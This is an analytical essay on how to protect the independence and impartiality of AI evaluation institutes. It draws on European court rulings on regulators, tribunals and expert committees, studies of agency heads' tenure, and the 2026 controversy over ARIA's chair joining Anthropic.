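Evidence from regulators suggests that governments prefer declining to reappoint agency heads to dismissing them. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of agency heads in Western Europe and found few clear dismissals. Among their examples of political replacement, by far the largest group was heads whom a government did not reappoint because it wanted to set its own direction. Portugal, for instance, did not reappoint its competition chief after he quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive measures against former state-owned utilities.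 Other heads resigned before anyone could dismiss them.

An official appointed for a single long term has no hope of renewal. Spain used this model for Lorenzo and Ormaetxea, whose six-year terms were not renewable. The official may still hope for a later job in government or at an AI company, so a waiting period after leaving office would help. A renewable five-year term is a reasonable second choice, especially if an independent panel decides on renewal.

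Ties to other employers can weaken the independence of staff below the director. AI institutes compete with companies for a small number of specialists, many of whom will come only for a year or two, or on secondment, lent by an employer to whom they later return. A seconded civil servant may be testing a model for the ministry that will decide her next promotion. An engineer on loan from a developer has a similar reason to avoid offending the company. The GDPR addresses this problem by requiring that each data protection authority choose its own staff and that they take direction only from its members.

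A ban on secondments would probably harm an AI institute's expertise more than it helped its independence. It would be more practical for the institute to write the appraisals of seconded staff and keep those staff away from tests in which their home employer has an interest. Permanent employees should hold the posts that decide on methods and approve reports. Short contracts for junior researchers are less of a concern, provided that the people who decide on renewal work inside the institute and have secure posts themselves.

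### Money and equipment

Secure tenure gives little protection to a director who has no money to run tests. The Electricity Directive therefore requires that a regulator have a separate budget and all the people and funds it needs. The GDPR also requires technical resources, premises and infrastructure. For an AI evaluator, these would include computing power and secure rooms for handling unreleased models. An institute that has to ask its ministry for computing time before each large test does not control its own programme, even if it has a separate budget.

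None of these rules gives a body the right to set its own income. The preamble to the EU's 2009 electricity directive, which the Court quoted in the Slovak case, states that a parliament may approve the regulator's budget without harming its autonomy. The GDPR permits financial control that does not affect independence. Auditors may therefore ask whether an institute wasted money on a test, but a finance ministry should not be able to refuse payment because it dislikes the institute's choice of model.

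Annual budgets let a government punish a report in the next spending round and describe the cut as a general saving. RAP, an organisation that works on energy policy, recommends budgets covering several years and funding sources written into law. This would suit AI evaluators because large evaluations need staff and equipment commitments that outlast a financial year, and because a cut in the middle of a three-year settlement is easier to notice than a low annual budget. The government could still reduce all public spending in an emergency, but it should have to show that the institute's share of the cut is no larger than that of comparable bodies.

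Fees from industry would reduce dependence on the treasury, but RAP warns that a badly designed fee can leave a regulator short of money or open to capture by the companies that pay. A compulsory levy on all large developers is safer than payment for each test, because no company can then reduce its bill by choosing a friendlier evaluator.

"Adequate" resources are hard to define in law. An energy regulator can compare its resources with those of similar regulators in other countries, but the cost of testing a frontier model depends on how capable the model is and how much access its developer gives. An institute could publish each year the tests it considered necessary but could not afford. That wouldn't force anyone to fund them, but readers would know which risks nobody had examined.

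### Evidence that formal rules work

Political scientists have asked whether agencies with stronger legal protection behave more independently. Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulators in seven sectors, including energy, financial markets and food safety, across 17 Western European countries. They scored formal independence with an index of rules on terms, dismissal, other offices, budgets and staffing. They took the index's weights from their earlier study of 175 agencies worldwide, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*.

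Actual independence is much harder to observe, so the study used the careers of 321 chief executives as a substitute. It measured how quickly an agency's heads changed and the share of changes of government followed by a new head within six months. It combined these measures into a single score and compared agencies while allowing for differences between countries, such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that could block a political decision.

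Formal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was modest. Raising formal independence by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, raised actual independence by about 0.2, or roughly a quarter of its own standard deviation of 0.82. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. By the study's estimates, Greece would need to be as law-abiding as Norway and also give its financial markets regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample for that regulator to be as independent in practice as Germany's.

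The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant. The earlier research they cite had mixed results. Maggetti found no important role for formal independence, while Egeberg and Trondal found that Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than ministry departments did. *The independence of regulatory authorities* takes the middle position that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

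For AI institutes, the way the study measures independence is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. A long-serving head may be independent or merely obliging, and both score as independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the careers of the longest-serving heads and saw no sign of subservience, which is some reassurance, but career data cannot reveal whether a head softened a report. Tenure rules may also keep heads in office longer without changing their decisions. The index gives very little weight to budget control and personnel policy, so the study is a poor test of whether a protected budget works.

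On this evidence, good statutory rules probably make political replacement of a regulator's head less common, and they are easier to change than a country's respect for law. But the regulators in the sample were already outside the ministerial hierarchy. An institute inside government starts with less protection than any of them, so the findings do not show how much a fixed term alone would protect it.

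### Renaming an institute: an invented case

Suppose a science ministry funds a National Institute for AI Safety. A statute gives the director a five-year term and allows dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. In her second year, the institute reports that a popular model helps users plan fraud. Four months later, the government uses a new statute to rename the institute the Centre for AI Security, remove consumer fraud from its mission and add cyber-defence. Under the new statute, the director's post ends with the old institute. The institute's staff, laboratory, agreements with developers and ten of its twelve test programmes transfer to the centre. The minister asks the director's deputy to act as head until further notice.

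The minister has dismissed nobody and can defend each step. Governments may rename public bodies, and an elected government may decide that cyber-defence is more urgent than fraud. Nobody can prove a link to the report, but the reasoning in the Hungarian case doesn't require one, because the centre does essentially the same work as the institute and the director has lost more than three years of her term for a reason that was not among the grounds for ending it when she took the job. The government could have had its new name and mission without cutting her term short if the statute had included one sentence making her head of the centre for the rest of it.

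The answer is less clear if the reform actually ends the work, for example if the new centre only trains civil servants to use AI. A testing specialist may then be the wrong person to run it. The Spanish ruling suggests the state should still have rules to protect her independence. These might let her complete and publish the tests already under way, and require someone other than the minister to confirm that her old tasks have ended. Paying her for the remaining years would be fair to her, but it would not reassure the next director, who might still expect to lose the job after an unwelcome report.

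Suppose instead that she had a one-year contract that expired in the week of the reform. The Hungarian ruling would not help her, because the government would not have cut her term short. But the government would have achieved the same result, and her successors would have learned the same lesson.

The deputy, meanwhile, has a draft report on the same company's next model. He would like the permanent post, and the minister has not said when she will fill it. He orders another month of tests, which he can justify on technical grounds, and the company releases the model before the tests finish. A fixed acting period and an independent selection panel would give him less reason to wait, though they would not guarantee an earlier report.

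## The appearance of impartiality

Secure posts and adequate budgets protect evaluators from government pressure, but an evaluator who has both may still own shares in the company whose model she tests. Courts treat such personal ties as a question of impartiality, and they rarely try to find out whether the tie influenced anyone's judgment.

### Actual bias and legitimate doubt

A court applying the subjective test looks for actual prejudice, while the objective test requires only facts that would justify a doubt about bias. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Kleyn and Others v. the Netherlands* (2003) that the affected person's fear of bias is important but not decisive, because it must be objectively justified.

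Courts rely mostly on the objective test because actual prejudice can rarely be proved. Judges and experts usually deliberate in private, and biased people may not know that they are biased. The objective test also lets a court find legitimate doubt, and so conclude that somebody else should have done the job, without making the serious personal accusation that someone was prejudiced.

In *Findlay v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights examined the powers of the major general who convened the court martial of Alexander Findlay, a British lance-sergeant. Findlay had held members of his own unit at pistol point in 1990 and pleaded guilty. As "convening officer", the major general decided the charges, appointed the members of the court martial and chose the officers who prosecuted and helped to defend Findlay. All five members ranked below the major general, and several served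 under his command. He could dissolve the court during the trial. The sentence of two years in prison and dismissal from the army took effect only once he had confirmed it, and he could change it as he saw fit.

An English court had refused to let Findlay challenge the result. It found that the court martial had followed the Army Act and saw no evidence of improper conduct or hostility by the court martial's legal adviser. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation without requiring such evidence, because the convening officer's roles gave Findlay objective grounds to doubt the court martial's impartiality. But they awarded nothing for his lost earnings, since they could not speculate about what a properly constituted court would have decided.

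One of the judges, Jan De Meyer, agreed with the result but objected to the Court's references to "appearances", because he thought judges should never decide anything on that basis. The Court, however, relied on ranks, appointments and powers that anyone could look up. His objection would be strong if "appearances" meant public suspicion, because a developer could then disqualify a tester by running a press campaign against her. Critics complain that some third-party auditors are too close to effective altruism. A tester would probably not fail the objective test just for believing that advanced AI is dangerous, but she probably would if she did paid work for a group campaigning against the release of a particular model.

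Britain had already passed a law to reform its courts martial when the European Court of Human Rights decided *Findlay v The United Kingdom* in February 1997, and the law came into force that April. In *Cooper v The United Kingdom* (2003), the Court upheld an air force court martial because its roles were sufficiently separate from the chain of command. An AI institute can separate its roles in a similar way. If one official selects the models, picks the testers and approves the report, that official has much the same combination of powers as the convening officer in Findlay's case. Having someone else approve the reports would remove the worst of the problem.

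### Advising first and judging later

A body's own earlier work may also give it a conflict. In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), a dairy association challenged a levy for producing too much milk. Four of the five judges had sat on the panel that advised the government on the disputed regulation and drafted a bill to make it retrospective. The European Court of Human Rights held that the association had legitimate grounds to fear that the judges felt bound by that advice, and that even a slightly justified doubt was enough to undermine the tribunal's impartiality.

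The Dutch Council of State also had both advisory and judicial functions, but in *Kleyn* the Court found no violation, by twelve votes to five. The Council had advised on a bill about planning procedures for large transport projects. Its judges then heard appeals from people whose homes or businesses lay near the planned route of the Betuweroute railway. The president of the bench had taken part in the advice. The majority held that the advice and the appeals did not concern "the same case" or "the same decision", because the Council had not expressed a view on the exact route. Judge Ress suggested testing for sameness by comparing the facts, the legal questions and the parties. Judge Thomassen, dissenting, pointed out that the bill was meant to apply directly to this railway, which the government was already planning.

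This distinction is useful for AI evaluators because many of them also advise developers. An institute that publishes general guidance on protecting models against misuse can later test a model whose developer followed that guidance, a situation that resembles *Kleyn*. If the institute's staff helped one developer design the safeguards on a particular model, the situation is much closer to *Procola*, and the same people should not grade those safeguards because a bad grade would be a criticism of their own advice.

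The institute can keep advising, provided that different people do the testing. EU medicines law has a comparable rule. When a company asks for a negative opinion to be re-examined, the committee must appoint a different rapporteur to lead the assessment.

The Dutch Council of State checked for such overlaps only if a party to the case raised a doubt, and the Court was not confident that this would always be enough. This approach would work even less well for AI evaluation, because outsiders often do not know who tested a model or who advised its developer. An evaluator therefore has to check for overlaps itself before each test.

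### Scientists and the right to good administration

EU law applies the objective test to scientists as well as judges. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on the right to good administration, requires EU institutions and agencies to handle people's affairs impartially. The article covers the AI Office, as part of the Commission, but not national institutes or private auditors.

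The Court of Justice has developed the test in disputes over the European Medicines Agency (EMA). An EMA committee gives an opinion on whether a medicine should be on the market, sometimes after consulting a group of outside experts, and the Commission then decides.

An official with no money at stake can still be the wrong person for a task. In *August Wolff* (C-680/16 P, 2019), a case about a hormone cream, the committee's rapporteur worked for BfArM, a German medicines authority that was in litigation with the manufacturer. The manufacturer lost in the General Court, the EU's lower court, but won on appeal to the Court of Justice, which annulled the Commission's decision. Oppenhoff & Partner (2019), the manufacturer's law firm, stressed the finding that overlapping offices can impair objective impartiality. The rapporteur's own conduct did not matter. An AI tester on loan from a data protection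 authority that is fighting the same developer in court would be in a comparable position.

*Pharma Mar* (C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P) limited how far an employer's interests count against its staff. The Commission had refused to authorise a treatment for a bone marrow cancer. Two of the experts consulted had an employment link to a university hospital, which controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a pharmaceutical company. The General Court treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal. Germany and Estonia appealed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023), Estonia told the judges that four of the 4,656 workers at its only university hospital made medicines. The Court held that a university hospital is not a pharmaceutical company merely because it controls one, but that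 the European Medicines Agency may not use experts who work for or collaborate with the controlled company.

The Court sent the case back without ruling on a second complaint, that one of the experts had helped to develop rival products. MedPath's *European Commission to Cover PharmaMar's Costs in Plitidepsin Case Against EMA* reports that the Commission then revoked its refusal and acknowledged that an expert had a conflict of interest as chief investigator at a company developing a rival product. If that is right, the problem was the expert's own role at that company, and the hospital link the judges had focused on was harmless.

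The most detailed ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (C-291/22 P, 2024). D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. One of the experts consulted was leading a company-sponsored trial of another medicine for the same condition. A second was advising two other drug companies on particular products. The General Court saw no conflict. It thought the trial medicine did not compete with Hopveus, because one was for people who wanted to drink less and the other for people who wanted to stop.

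The Court of Justice found this too narrow, since a patient may move from one aim to the other and a doctor may change the prescription. It also rejected several common defences:

- **The group decided together.** A member with a conflict can still influence the others, and nobody can measure that influence, because the discussions are confidential.
- **The expert did not lead the group.** Ordinary members can have considerable influence too.
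- **The company had no proof of bias.** It did not need any, because objective impartiality does not depend on what the expert said or did.
- **The agency's own policy allowed it.** The agency had to read its policy in line with the Charter. An expert who is leading a sponsored trial of a rival product cannot take part in the group's work at all, even if he leaves before the vote.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment for these errors but did not itself decide whether the two medicines were rivals. It annulled the Commission's refusal for a different reason, that the agency had consulted a specially assembled group instead of its standing group on psychiatry. *D & A Pharma* is therefore strong authority on what impartiality requires, but the Court did not annul the refusal because of a proven conflict of interest.

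### Common ties in AI evaluation

The 2016 version of the medicines agency's conflict policy, which applied in both *Pharma Mar* and *D & A Pharma*, generally barred people with current jobs or financial interests in the industry. Past interests often counted for three years, and sometimes longer. The rules were stricter for people who chaired committees or led assessments. The table applies this approach and the Court's reasoning to AI testers.

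| Tie to a developer | Nearest legal guide | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recent employment | The agency's ban on current employees and its limits on past interests | No tests of the former employer's models for a fixed period, and none ever of a model the person helped to build |
| Shares or share options | The agency's ban on current financial interests | Sell them first, or take no part in tests of that developer's or its rivals' models |
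| Research grant | The sponsored trial in *D & A Pharma* and the hospital in *Pharma Mar* | A grant for the tester's own project disqualifies her while it runs; a grant to another department of her university does not |
| Job offer | No direct ruling | Report serious talks at once and stop testing the models concerned |
| Joint publication | *Kleyn* on earlier advice and *Pharma Mar* on collaboration | An old paper on general methods is harmless; a current joint project, or a paper vouching for the model under test, is not |

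Conflicts of interest involving rival companies are a bigger problem in AI than in most of medicine. Under its policy, the agency gave special attention to rival products only when there were one or two of them, on the theory that a crowded market dilutes any one expert's interest. The Court left open whether that was too narrow. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their general-purpose systems compete for many of the same customers. A tester with shares in one of these companies may profit from a bad result for any of the others, so barring her only from testing that company's models would leave this conflict in place.

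Job offers are the hardest tie to control because the tester may be the only person at the evaluator who knows about them. British rules on later employment address part of this problem. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered the risks when Liam Booth-Smith, a former special adviser in Downing Street, proposed to join Anthropic, and the rules required former Crown servants to follow the committee's advice. But reviewing a tester's next job does nothing about a report she softened while hoping to get it. Requiring testers to disclose serious job talks would help, especially if developers had to disclose them too.

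Companies brought all three medicines cases after decisions that went against them. A developer whose model passes a test has no reason to complain that the tester was too friendly, and members of the public who might complain know little about the tester's ties. AI evaluators therefore cannot rely on complaints for enforcement. They need someone outside the testing team to examine declarations before work starts.

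Unlike a medicines committee, an AI evaluator can keep records of who wrote each task, ran each test and changed the scoring. If a conflict of interest comes to light afterwards, these records would show which tests a colleague without a conflict should repeat first. Under the Court's approach they would not remove the doubt about impartiality, because the conflicted tester may also have influenced colleagues in conversation.

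### The shortage of qualified people

The companies that build AI models hold much of the knowledge needed to test them, and many people who could test them well have worked for one of these companies, own its shares or write papers with its staff. Strict rules against these ties might leave an institute with independent testers who miss dangerous capabilities, and the public would be worse off.

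The Court of Justice took the same concern seriously in *Pharma Mar*. University staff were the most important part of the medicines agency's network of experts, and excluding everyone at a hospital with a small manufacturing unit risked a shortage in some fields. Under *D & A Pharma*, the need for expertise can justify some relaxation of objective impartiality, but the agency may not weaken its safeguards too far on the pretext of widening its choice of experts. Commentators at LexisNexis, a legal publisher, expect that ruling to cause the agency difficulties.

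The shortage of experienced people is a good reason to let former employees of developers work at an institute, since a ban would exclude them for ties that weaken with time. It is a much weaker reason to let a tester keep shares in a developer, because she would know just as much after selling them. But shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and she may then have to avoid frontier models altogether or work on methods.

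An institute can also consult experts who have a financial interest without giving them a say in the result. The medicines agency's policy made an exception for "expert witnesses", who could have current financial interests. Similarly, a developer's engineer could explain how a model works and answer the testers' questions, but not help choose the tests or interpret the results.

Disclosure, the mildest remedy, lets managers and readers see a tie but does not remove it. The consultant in *D & A Pharma* had declared which products he advised on, and the Court still found that the General Court was wrong to accept his participation on the grounds it gave. Disclosure alone is probably enough for minor or old ties, such as a joint paper from five years ago.

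Recusal, or withdrawing from a particular matter, works when a person's current tie affects only a small part of their job. They must withdraw from planning the tests and discussing the results as well as from the final approval. A colleague must also be able to take over, and a small team may have only one specialist in, say, biological risks. Borrowing a specialist from another institute would be better than letting the person with the conflict take part.

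A cooling-off period suits past employment because loyalties and inside knowledge usually weaken over time. It does not resolve a continuing tie, such as unsold shares or a right to return to the old job. Its length is a matter of judgement, which the medicines agency wanted to balance against keeping experts' knowledge up to date, and that knowledge ages quickly in AI. For ordinary testers, a reasonable starting point seems to be one year without working on a former employer's models, during which they can do other work at the institute. Those who approve reports should probably wait longer.

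### The chair of ARIA

A British dispute in September 2026 concerned a conflict of interest too broad for recusal to handle easily. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI, but it is not an AI evaluator. On 2 September its chair, Matt Clifford, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He intended to remain ARIA's chair. The Stack reported that he would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. He also had a link to AI testing, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* listed him in February 2025 as a member of AISI's advisory board.

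Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister two days after the announcement. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" but did not accuse Clifford of favouring Anthropic. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal to resolve.

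Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The science minister replied to Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald (2026) explained that officials had learned of the planned move on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and information from his work at ARIA was not to be used to the company's advantage. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards.

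McDonald did not directly answer the question about the limits of recusal, but the terms for the transition suggest an answer. Clifford had to withdraw from any discussion that could, even indirectly, give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit by influencing the wider AI sector. At an agency with so much AI work, a chair who applied this rule strictly would miss a large part of his job, while one who applied it loosely would be relying on his own judgement of what helps his employer. Recusal also doesn't remove Clifford's existing knowledge of ARIA's plans.

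The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford neither took part in the licence discussions nor saw them, and that ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. That is a good answer to a charge of actual bias but a weaker one to legitimate doubt about his impartiality, because a chair normally helps to oversee those executives.

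The government was right to assess the conflict before the public knew about it, and a short handover can be better for an agency than a sudden vacancy. But even a short handover would be hard to defend at an AI institute. A chair who worked for one frontier developer would have to withdraw from tests of that developer's models and its rivals' models, which would leave the chair very little to do.

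## Whether a body inside a ministry can be independent

A chair with a conflict of interest can resign, as Clifford did, but a testing unit cannot leave its ministry when the ministry has a stake in the results. Most safety institutes belong to a ministry or a similar body. European courts have ruled on several bodies inside the executive and accepted some of them as independent enough. Much depends on which standard applies. Data protection authorities need complete independence, but the weaker standard of functional separation lets a unit stay inside a larger authority if it has real autonomy and its own staff and resources.

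### An environmental adviser inside the planning department

Northern Ireland's Department of the Environment had two jobs that could conflict. It drew up land-use plans and was the region's only official adviser on their environmental effects. A 2001 EU directive required planners to consult an environmental authority before adopting a plan, so when the department published a draft plan for the north of the region in 2005, it had to consult itself.

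The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Department of the Environment for Northern Ireland v Seaport (NI) Ltd* (2011) describes a department that controlled four agencies. The agencies had no legal identity of their own, but each had its own staff, administrative resources and premises. One agency, the Planning Service, wrote the plans, and another, the Environment and Heritage Service, employed the environmental experts. Seaport, a company that had commented on the draft plan, sued. The High Court in Belfast agreed with Seaport that the law should have provided for a different body to be consulted on the department's own plans.

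On appeal, the department argued that it had no duty to consult anyone because it already had all the relevant expertise. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg partly agreed. Landmark Chambers' *Seaport (NI) Ltd, Magherafelt District Council and Others*, a note from the chambers of the United Kingdom's barrister, records that the Court disagreed with its Advocate General and upheld the British case. Northern Ireland did not have to create or designate another authority. But if no other body in the administration could be consulted, the duty to consult would have had no practical effect without a functional separation inside the department. An internal unit had to have "real autonomy", in particular its own staff and administrative resources, so that it could give an objective opinion on the department's plan. The Court left the Northern Irish judges to verify whether the department met this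 requirement.

In its judgment, the Court did not discuss who appointed the head of the environmental agency, who could dismiss that person, or whether the department could give instructions. Presumably an opinion written on instruction would not be objective, but the Court set no rule on this. Nor did it comment on how closely the two agencies had worked together. The Planning Service had asked the environmental agency for advice on the contents of the plans, and the department then consulted the same agency on the resulting plans. This is uncomfortably close to *Procola*, where judges ruled on a regulation they had helped to prepare.

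Much of this leniency comes from the directive, which required an authority with environmental responsibilities but did not require it to be independent. The opinion was also only advice, and the public could read and comment on both the draft plan and the environmental report. The Court stressed that Northern Ireland had only one environmental authority, whereas England, Scotland and Wales each had several. *Seaport* is therefore weak support for placing a reviewer inside the department under review when a separate body is available.

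The court also ruled that the planning authority could set the deadline for comments case by case, but had to give consultees a genuine opportunity to express their opinions in good time. Even an AI institute with excellent staff and its own computers would lack that opportunity if it received a complex model three days before release.

### The Austrian data protection authority

Austria's data protection authority had more formal protection than the Northern Irish agency. *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an authority with six part-time members. The Federal President appointed them for five-year terms on the government's proposal, and a statute declared them independent and free from instructions. Five came from lists put forward by professional bodies, the Austrian states and the president of the Supreme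 Court. The sixth had to be a lawyer from the federal administration.

Under the authority's internal rules, the sixth member managed its day-to-day business. That post had always gone to an official of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. The Chancellery also supplied the authority's staff and equipment, and the Chancellor was entitled to information about every aspect of its work at any time.

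Austria argued that this was functional independence and that the directive required no more. The Court held that freedom from instructions was essential but not sufficient, and found three defects.

The managing member was still a civil servant with a superior. Austrian law told superiors to guide their staff, correct their mistakes and encourage their promotion according to performance. The superior could not lawfully tell the managing member how to decide a case, but the managing member might still decide with the next promotion in mind. Austria replied that the authority had chosen this arrangement in its own internal rules and could change it. The Court rejected this because the state had to provide the legal guarantees. By the same reasoning, a director on loan from the ministry would not be independent just because the AI institute preferred that arrangement.

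The second defect was that all the office's staff were Chancellery officials under the same kind of supervision. Austria said the staff only carried out the members' decisions. But the members had other jobs and a heavy workload, so they relied on the staff, and the authority was responsible for supervising the staff's employer. An AI institute might have a similar weakness if its board of distinguished outsiders met four times a year while ministry officials chose the tests and drafted the reports.

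The Court's third objection was to the Chancellor's right to information, which covered all aspects of the authority's work and had no conditions attached. Austria defended the right as a democratic link between the authority and parliament. The Court had accepted reporting to parliament in the German case of 2010, so the problem was probably the Chancellor's standing access to unfinished work. A tester who knows that a minister can ask for her draft at any time may write it differently.

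Germany, supporting Austria, argued that limited supervision was compatible even with the independence of judges. Both governments also said that the authority met the EU's test for a court or tribunal and must therefore be independent enough. The Court replied that "complete independence" had its own meaning, based on the directive's wording and aims. A body could qualify as a tribunal and still lack the independence required of a data protection authority. The difference makes sense because a court usually decides disputes that others bring to it, whereas this authority had to monitor the government that employed its staff.

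The Court conceded to Austria that a data protection authority did not need a separate budget. A state could place the authority under a ministry for budgetary purposes, provided that the supply of staff and equipment did not compromise its independence. The ministry could not supervise the authority's staff. So the Court did not exclude these authorities from government altogether, although the European Data Protection Supervisor read the German case that way. The GDPR is now stricter about budgets.

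### Rail bodies and transport ministers

A 2004 directive required every EU state to have a permanent body to investigate rail accidents. The body had to be independent of railway companies, track managers, regulators and any other party whose interests could conflict with its task. The directive did not name ministries, but a transport minister may also control a railway.

This was the problem in *Commission v Poland* (C-530/16). The State Commission on Rail Accident Investigation's *Annual Report for 2018* describes the Polish investigator as fully independent of the bodies on the list. The investigator adopted its decisions by resolution, and its president decided which cases to open. But it was based in the infrastructure ministry and acted on the minister's behalf. Ministry departments handled its personnel and finances, and the minister set its internal rules, size and structure. The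 minister was also responsible for the state-owned company that managed most of the track, so an investigator who blamed an accident on poor maintenance would have been criticising a company under the same minister.

The European Commission complained that the investigator had no status guaranteeing its independence in organisation, legal structure and decision-making, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Asunto C-530/16* (2017). In June 2018 the Court ruled against Poland over the investigator. The Court's definition of independence was close to the one in the German case, but required only freedom from those whose interests could conflict with the investigator's task. Whether a ministry is a suitable place for an AI evaluator therefore depends partly on what else the ministry does. A ministry that only pays for AI research is less of a problem than one that is buying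 the model under test.

The ruling did not quickly move the investigator out of the ministry, which still ran the investigator's administration at the end of 2018. In a later report, the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation says that Poland complies with the directive that replaced the 2004 one, but the commission is describing its own legal position.

Italy did better in an earlier case about its rail regulator, an office in the transport ministry. In its *Judgment in Case C-369/11 Commission v Italy* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Italy had failed to make its track manager independent, but that the European Commission had not proved the same about the regulator. The directive on rail charges expressly allowed the transport ministry to be the regulator, so placing the regulator there could not by itself be a breach.

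Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications used a similar argument to defend its accident investigators. It said that the rail safety directive did not prohibit putting such a unit inside a ministry and that Austria had a comparable arrangement. The ministry may have read the directive correctly, but its argument doesn't fully answer the European Commission, which also objected that the minister governed both the track manager and the state railway operator.

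EU legislation has since become stricter and now requires rail regulators to be separate from every other public or private body. Trenvista's *EC takes Hungary to the CJEU over lack of independence* reports that the European Commission has taken Hungary to court because its rail regulator is a unit of the construction and transport ministry. Legislators can therefore bar a body from being part of a ministry even where judges have tolerated it.

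### Two American bodies for European complaints

EU law allows personal data to flow freely to another country if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately, which means its protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The difficulty for the United States has been surveillance by its intelligence agencies and the lack of an independent body to hear complaints from Europeans.

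The 2016 Privacy Shield agreement provided for an Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who the American government promised would be independent of the intelligence agencies. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the European Commission's approval of Privacy Shield in *Schrems II* (C-311/18). The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary and was an integral part of the department. The Court found no particular guarantees against dismissal and nothing to show that the Ombudsperson could bind the intelligence agencies.

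President Biden replaced the Ombudsperson in 2022 with the Data Protection Review Court. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) notes that, despite its name, the court is an administrative body created by an executive order. It sits within the Justice Department. The Attorney General appoints its judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms and can remove them only on listed grounds, such as misconduct or incapacity. Neither the Attorney General nor the intelligence agencies may interfere in the judges' work, and the judges' decisions bind the agencies.

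Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that this body was neither independent nor impartial. The EU's General Court dismissed his case (T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*, the court's reasons were that the body had defined rules on appointment, limited grounds for removing its members and protection against executive influence. The Ombudsperson and the Review Court were both inside the executive, so their location cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. The most important differences were protection from removal and the power to make binding decisions.

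However, noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, a reaction from the privacy group that Schrems founded, objects that the new guarantees of the judges' independence rest on an executive order, not a law. A president can revoke such an order without Congress. The order is stronger than the promise by Saxony's governing parties in the prosecutor cases, because officials must obey it while it is in force. But it is less durable than a statute, and the executive that can withdraw it is the one the Review Court's judges need protection from.

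Events since Biden left office have made this weakness more serious. The Attorney General must consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, when appointing the judges. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May that removing two of them was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. EU Law Analysis (2025), a blog on European law, points out that the General Court did not consider recent American developments, although some of the guarantees it relied on already appear weaker. The Review Court's judges are protected only by the order and the regulation made under it, so they lack whatever protection *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves to American officials who are protected by statute.

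The General Court may still have been right, because it was reviewing a decision that the European Commission took in July 2023, and EU courts normally judge such a decision by the facts and law at the time. The later dismissals are a reason to doubt whether the decision should remain in force. The Commission has to monitor American law and can suspend or repeal the decision if the protection no longer holds.

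Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 on four grounds, which *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union sets out. In the first, he disputes the General Court's assessment of the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges. In the second, he argues that the General Court should have considered what kind of legal text created the Review Court, not only the safeguards in that text. The other two concern the bulk collection of data. The General Court's judgment stands unless the Court of Justice sets it aside.

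The precedent is fragile in any case. Lawfare, an American legal publication, suggests that the judgment may owe more to the challenger's weak arguments than to the agreement's strength, and Schrems called the challenge rather narrow. A government could reasonably copy the Review Court's rules on removal for its AI institute, but it should put them in a statute.

### OLAF and Eurostat

Two departments of the European Commission, OLAF and Eurostat, have unusually strong protection from the Commission itself, though neither has its own legal personality. OLAF, the anti-fraud office, investigates fraud against the EU budget and serious misconduct by EU staff, including the Commission's own. Eurostat, the statistics office, publishes figures on government deficits and debt that other Commission officials use to enforce the EU's budget rules.

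OLAF's protection is mostly in Regulation 883/2013:

- Its Director-General serves a single seven-year term and may not seek or take instructions from the Commission, a government or any other institution.
- If the Director-General thinks that a Commission measure threatens OLAF's independence, he or she can take the Commission to the Court of Justice.
- The Commission must consult a supervisory committee of five outside experts before it disciplines the Director-General. The committee monitors OLAF's work but may not interfere in current investigations.
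- OLAF has its own line in the Commission's part of the EU budget.

The 1999 decision that created OLAF also gives its head, the Director-General, the power to appoint staff. The Director-General has the right to sue, and Giovanni Kessler, who then held the post, used it in 2016 after the Commission lifted his immunity at the request of the Belgian authorities.

Eurostat's rules deal more with how it does its work than with how long its head serves. Under Regulation 223/2009, as amended in 2015, its Director-General alone decides on statistical methods and on the content and timing of publications, and may not take instructions on them. An outside advisory board reports every year on how Eurostat applies the European Statistics Code of Practice. The code also requires that early access to figures be limited, justified, controlled and publicly known, whereas the Austrian Chancellor could demand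 anything at any time.

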